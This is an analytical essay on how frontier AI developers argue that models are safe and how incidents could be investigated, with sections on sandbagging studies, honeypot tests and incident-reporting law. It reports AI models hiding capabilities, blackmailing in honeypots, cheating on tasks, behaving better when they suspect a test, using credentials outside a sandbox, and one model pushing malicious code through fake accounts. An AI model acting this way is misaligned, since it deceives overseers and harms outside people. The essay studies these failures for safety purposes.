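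The sketch defines an unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No capability test produces such a number. Experts have to judge how likely a catastrophe would be if the model stayed within its limits, so much of the argument depends on their judgment.

The inability warrant has several known exceptions. Users may find better prompts than the testers did, or thieves may steal the model and retrain it. The model may also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. In the first phase, the blue team read transcripts, varied the prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity, but classified only one model correctly.

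Extra training on the task is a more powerful way to uncover hidden abilities. A summary in *All Publications*, the research group FAR.AI's list of its papers, reports that such training reliably restored the full performance of sandbagging models. It also improved models that had hidden nothing, so testers may not know whether they have uncovered an ability or taught a new one. This distinction matters less if an attacker could give the model the same training.

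Testers can also compare a model's answers to the same questions under different conditions. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers gave models harmless questions, sometimes with a note claiming that the questions belonged to a dangerous-capability test. They also trained the models on artificial documents that supported this claim. They counted only questions that the same model had answered correctly without the note, so a wrong answer was unlikely to mean that the question was too hard. Because the researchers had instructed these models to underperform on dangerous-capability tests, the experiment can check a detection method but cannot show how often models deliberately underperform without such instructions.

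The inability warrant also covers less as models improve. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Inability can therefore still support a claim about new weapons, but for known weapons Anthropic has to rely on safeguards and access controls.

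### When a model behaves well in tests

Testers cannot try every situation a model will meet, so they try a sample of difficult ones and infer how it will behave in the rest. The backing for this inference, the test-to-deployment warrant, is evidence that models that behave well in some situations also tend to behave well in quite different ones. The warrant may fail if a situation is unlike any in the tests, if the developer trained the model on the tests themselves, or if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

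Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used honeypots, fictional situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. A model might be able to blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, took the opportunity in 22 per cent of cases on average. The researchers then trained copies of it on different material, which they measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes:

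| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour did little on their own, even though the situations closely resembled the test. Examples of the model advising a user who faced a dilemma worked much better, although the model did not face the dilemma itself. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

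In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. Blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent of cases, although the stories did not target blackmail. In tests on smaller models, the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on near-copies of the honeypots reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots but not in separate automated audits. Such training removes a warning sign and may leave most of the misbehaviour in place. Anthropic had used some training of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

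Seven months later, a colleague, Lindsey (2026), gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models. He said alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Both accounts can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues searched for training methods that carry over and found some, while Lindsey described how such training often turns out. Kutasov and colleagues used a few measures and mostly older models. Their experiments support a fairly specific warrant, that training a model in the reasons for good behaviour carries over better than training it on examples alone. They give less reason to trust a new model in use, because their final measurements were also tests. Kutasov and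 colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

### Models that suspect a test

A test can also mislead when the model recognises it as a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour rate on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to zero, but rose to about 8 per cent when researchers partly suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The original score had therefore reflected the model's ability to spot a test as well as its usual behaviour.

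Newer models seem to react more strongly to being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) gave two models a task on which they could cheat. In some runs the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This cut Fable 5.1's cheating rate from 57 to 53 per cent and Fable 5.2's from 34 to 7 per cent. The larger drop is what one would expect if Fable 5.2 behaved better when it knew it was being tested, though the comparison used only one artificial task and peralice calls the work tentative.

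In Anthropic's own audits, an investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far recognising a test shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. It criticises Anthropic for saying little or nothing about whether awareness of the test made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because awareness does not weaken the warrant if the model acts as it would have anyway.

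*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports an even higher rate on a different measure: a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Help Net Security reported in November that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the new model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The improvement may be genuine, but the test cannot show how much of it would remain if the model did not suspect a test.

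Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing models' hacking abilities when some of them acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

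In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the evaluation in simulation for UK AISI. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Mistaking reality for a test therefore cannot fully explain its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is real.

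UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But they disagree about why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested, and only better training would be a good reason to trust the newer models in use.

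Developers could rely less on this warrant if they caught bad behaviour after release. A common method is to have one AI system read another's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI found that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. One reason, according to Lindsey, is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

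### What the law requires after an incident

A near miss like the one in July could teach every developer something. Aviation has a working cycle that leads from a report, through an investigation and a public answer, to a changed rule. The laws on frontier AI concentrate on the report:

| Source of reports | What it covers | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, other serious harm, disrupted infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
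| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, some injuries and deaths, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | State officials |
| Public databases | Whatever contributors or news outlets notice | None | Everyone |
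| Company disclosures | Whatever the company decides to publish | None | Everyone |

The legal definitions leave out many near misses. The July attack injured nobody, and Mythos 5 tried to deceive an outside programmer instead of its developer, so the attack would probably not have counted under California's law. That law also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. The exclusion is sensible, since otherwise developers would have to report their own successful tests, but it leaves the company to recognise important results.

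Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor have wider coverage. They draw largely on news stories, so they contain many chatbot mistakes and deepfakes but little about what happens inside a developer. Developers can report some of this themselves. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report dated 9 October 2026 on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and the company's internal use. An airline's near-miss reports contain the same kind of material, but Anthropic chooses what to include in its report.

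Feakins and colleagues think that developers are already well placed to keep hazard logs because of their tests, blog posts and system cards. These logs resemble the hazard records used in rail. A company can link its log to a tracking system that assigns someone to deal with each hazard, whereas publishing a blog post doesn't give anyone that job.

### Who investigates, and who has to answer

No public body has the specific job of investigating frontier AI accidents, as the NTSB does for air accidents. UK AISI investigated an incident in its own tests, and Anthropic investigated the behaviour of its own model. Both published their findings, but each had a stake in the result. When they disagreed about the newer models, no third party had the authority to settle it. The evaluation group METR investigated another incident, involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, but METR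 cannot compel companies to cooperate.

California bars developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents for reporting a serious danger, and large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. These laws protect people who expose an employer's wrongdoing, but they do less for an engineer who wants to admit her own mistake or a company that fears a lawsuit if it describes a near miss honestly. American pilots have had protection when they report their own mistakes since the 1970s.

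Nobody has to reply in public to the advice from Järviniemi and colleagues, whereas the US Department of Transportation has 90 days to respond to NTSB recommendations. The July incident did lead UK AISI to improve its sandboxing and monitoring. By the time Anthropic released version 5.1 in September, it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. But these organisations were changing their own practices and assessments, and there is little sign so far that an incident has led to a new rule for everyone else.

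The US Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to hand over records. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents. Axios reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. These powers could reveal facts that companies would leave out of voluntary reports. But the commission is looking for unfair or deceptive conduct, not for the reasons a model misbehaved. Companies may also record fewer near misses if they expect a prosecutor to read the records. HSE's dual role delayed the lessons of Buncefield for a similar reason.

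In September 2026, the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. If an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other, the channel could help keep the victim from mistaking an accident for a deliberate act. That would be valuable, but learning from an incident requires more than passing on a warning. A government may also be reluctant to reveal an incident that exposes a weakness in its own systems.

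### What a billion users can show

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, so frontier models build up a record of use faster than any aircraft. That record is good evidence about common faults. If a model gives bad advice about tax returns once in 10,000 conversations, people will notice many cases within days, and the developer can measure whether a correction worked.

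A record of use is much weaker evidence about catastrophes. Suppose people have 10 billion conversations with a model in a year and nobody uses it to carry out a mass-casualty attack. By the zero-failure bound, the 95 per cent upper limit is about three attacks per 10 billion conversations. At the same level of use, the record therefore cannot rule out an average of about three attacks a year. If there had been 100 billion conversations that year and still no attack, the limit per conversation would be ten times lower, but the limit per year would still be about three.

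Most of those conversations are also irrelevant. If one in 100 million came from a person with the intention and the means to carry out an attack, the 10 billion conversations would contain only 100 relevant cases. The upper limit on the chance of success per attempt would then be about 3 per cent. Even this figure assumes that next year's attackers will be like last year's. Unlike pumps, attackers can learn from one another. Someone who finds a way around a safeguard can publish it, and others can use it the next day.

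The model may also be replaced quickly. Anthropic released version 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version ten weeks later, on 9 November. Rushby argues that an airliner type's clean record can support confidence in up to about ten times as much further use, provided the type stays the same. By that reasoning, ten clean weeks might support confidence in another hundred, but most users may have moved to a successor by then.

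### When evidence carries over to the next model

A developer can reuse some evidence from one release to the next. Evidence about capabilities transfers well between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because they are the same model with different safeguards. If testers find that Mythos cannot do something, Fable should not be able to do it either. But evidence about how well Fable's safeguards block misuse does not transfer to Mythos, because Mythos's safeguards are more permissive.

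Evidence about a training method can also apply to a new model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that these methods will help with the same failures in a somewhat larger model, but the developer still has to apply the method to the new model and test the result. The study also covered failures that researchers already knew how to measure, and a new model may fail in a new way. Kutasov and colleagues likewise say they lack systematic evidence about how their methods will scale.

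Evidence about how one model behaves transfers least well to other models. Anyone who used Fable 5.1 to predict how its successor would react to a test would have expected almost no change in cheating, and would have been badly wrong. Anthropic still has to assess each model quickly, and can save time by concentrating on what has changed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the latest system card, describes the card's section on alignment risk as an update "as a delta", meaning a difference from the previous assessment.

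The FAA reviewed the 737 MAX in a similar way, as a set of changes to an approved aircraft, and missed that an old sensor had become more important. This approach is harder to justify for a neural network. An aircraft has parts that the manufacturer has left alone, even if a change elsewhere can affect them. Further training can alter numbers throughout a network, so a developer cannot assume that last year's evidence still covers any part of the model. Assessing the differences therefore requires a new set of broad tests to find them.

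### Proposals for learning from incidents

One proposal is an independent investigator for AI, modelled on the NTSB. It would need legal power to obtain records and the model itself, and would leave punishment to others. Its job would be easier than the NTSB's in one respect, because it could rerun an incident with the same model. Järviniemi and colleagues were able to put Mythos 5 back into copies of the same situation and vary the details, which no investigator can do with an airline crew. For this, the law would have to make developers preserve a model after an incident, even if they had replaced it. Investigators would also need access to the model's internal activity because, as Lindsey notes, these inquiries often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

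An AI incident investigator could use the developer's engineers while keeping control of the conclusions, as the NTSB does with engineers from the companies it investigates. Critics can object that most people with the necessary skills work for the developers and that an investigator would see valuable secrets, but the NTSB faces both problems too. UK AISI already has much of the expertise, but it could not credibly act as the independent investigator of an incident in its own tests.

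Confidential reporting would be cheaper. Engineers at developers and testing organisations could send near misses to a body with no power to punish them, as pilots do with NASA. The main difficulty would be keeping reports anonymous, because frontier AI has only a handful of large developers. NASA can remove an airline's name and leave a useful report, but a description of an unusual training method might be enough to identify the company. The scheme would also need legal protection, with the same exceptions as in aviation, because the Federal Trade Commission or a plaintiff might otherwise be able to obtain the reports.

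The third model is peer review of the kind INPO carries out at nuclear plants. Staff from several developers would visit another developer, watch how it tests and monitors its models, and grade it. Simpson and colleagues argue that voluntary initiatives can draw on companies' expertise to address new risks, and they direct some of their recommendations to the Frontier Model Forum. Because the reviewers would be competitors, each visit would raise concerns about trade secrets and antitrust law. AI developers also don't share accident costs the way nuclear companies do, which gives those companies a stake in each other's safety, and American AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC.

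Confidential reporting seems the best place to start because it can work before anyone agrees on how safe a model has to be. An investigator would add more but would need legislation and scarce experts. Peer review would probably achieve the least for now. INPO's teams could compare a nuclear plant with written standards and report a poor grade to executives who had reason to fear the NRC, but AI reviewers would have neither advantage.
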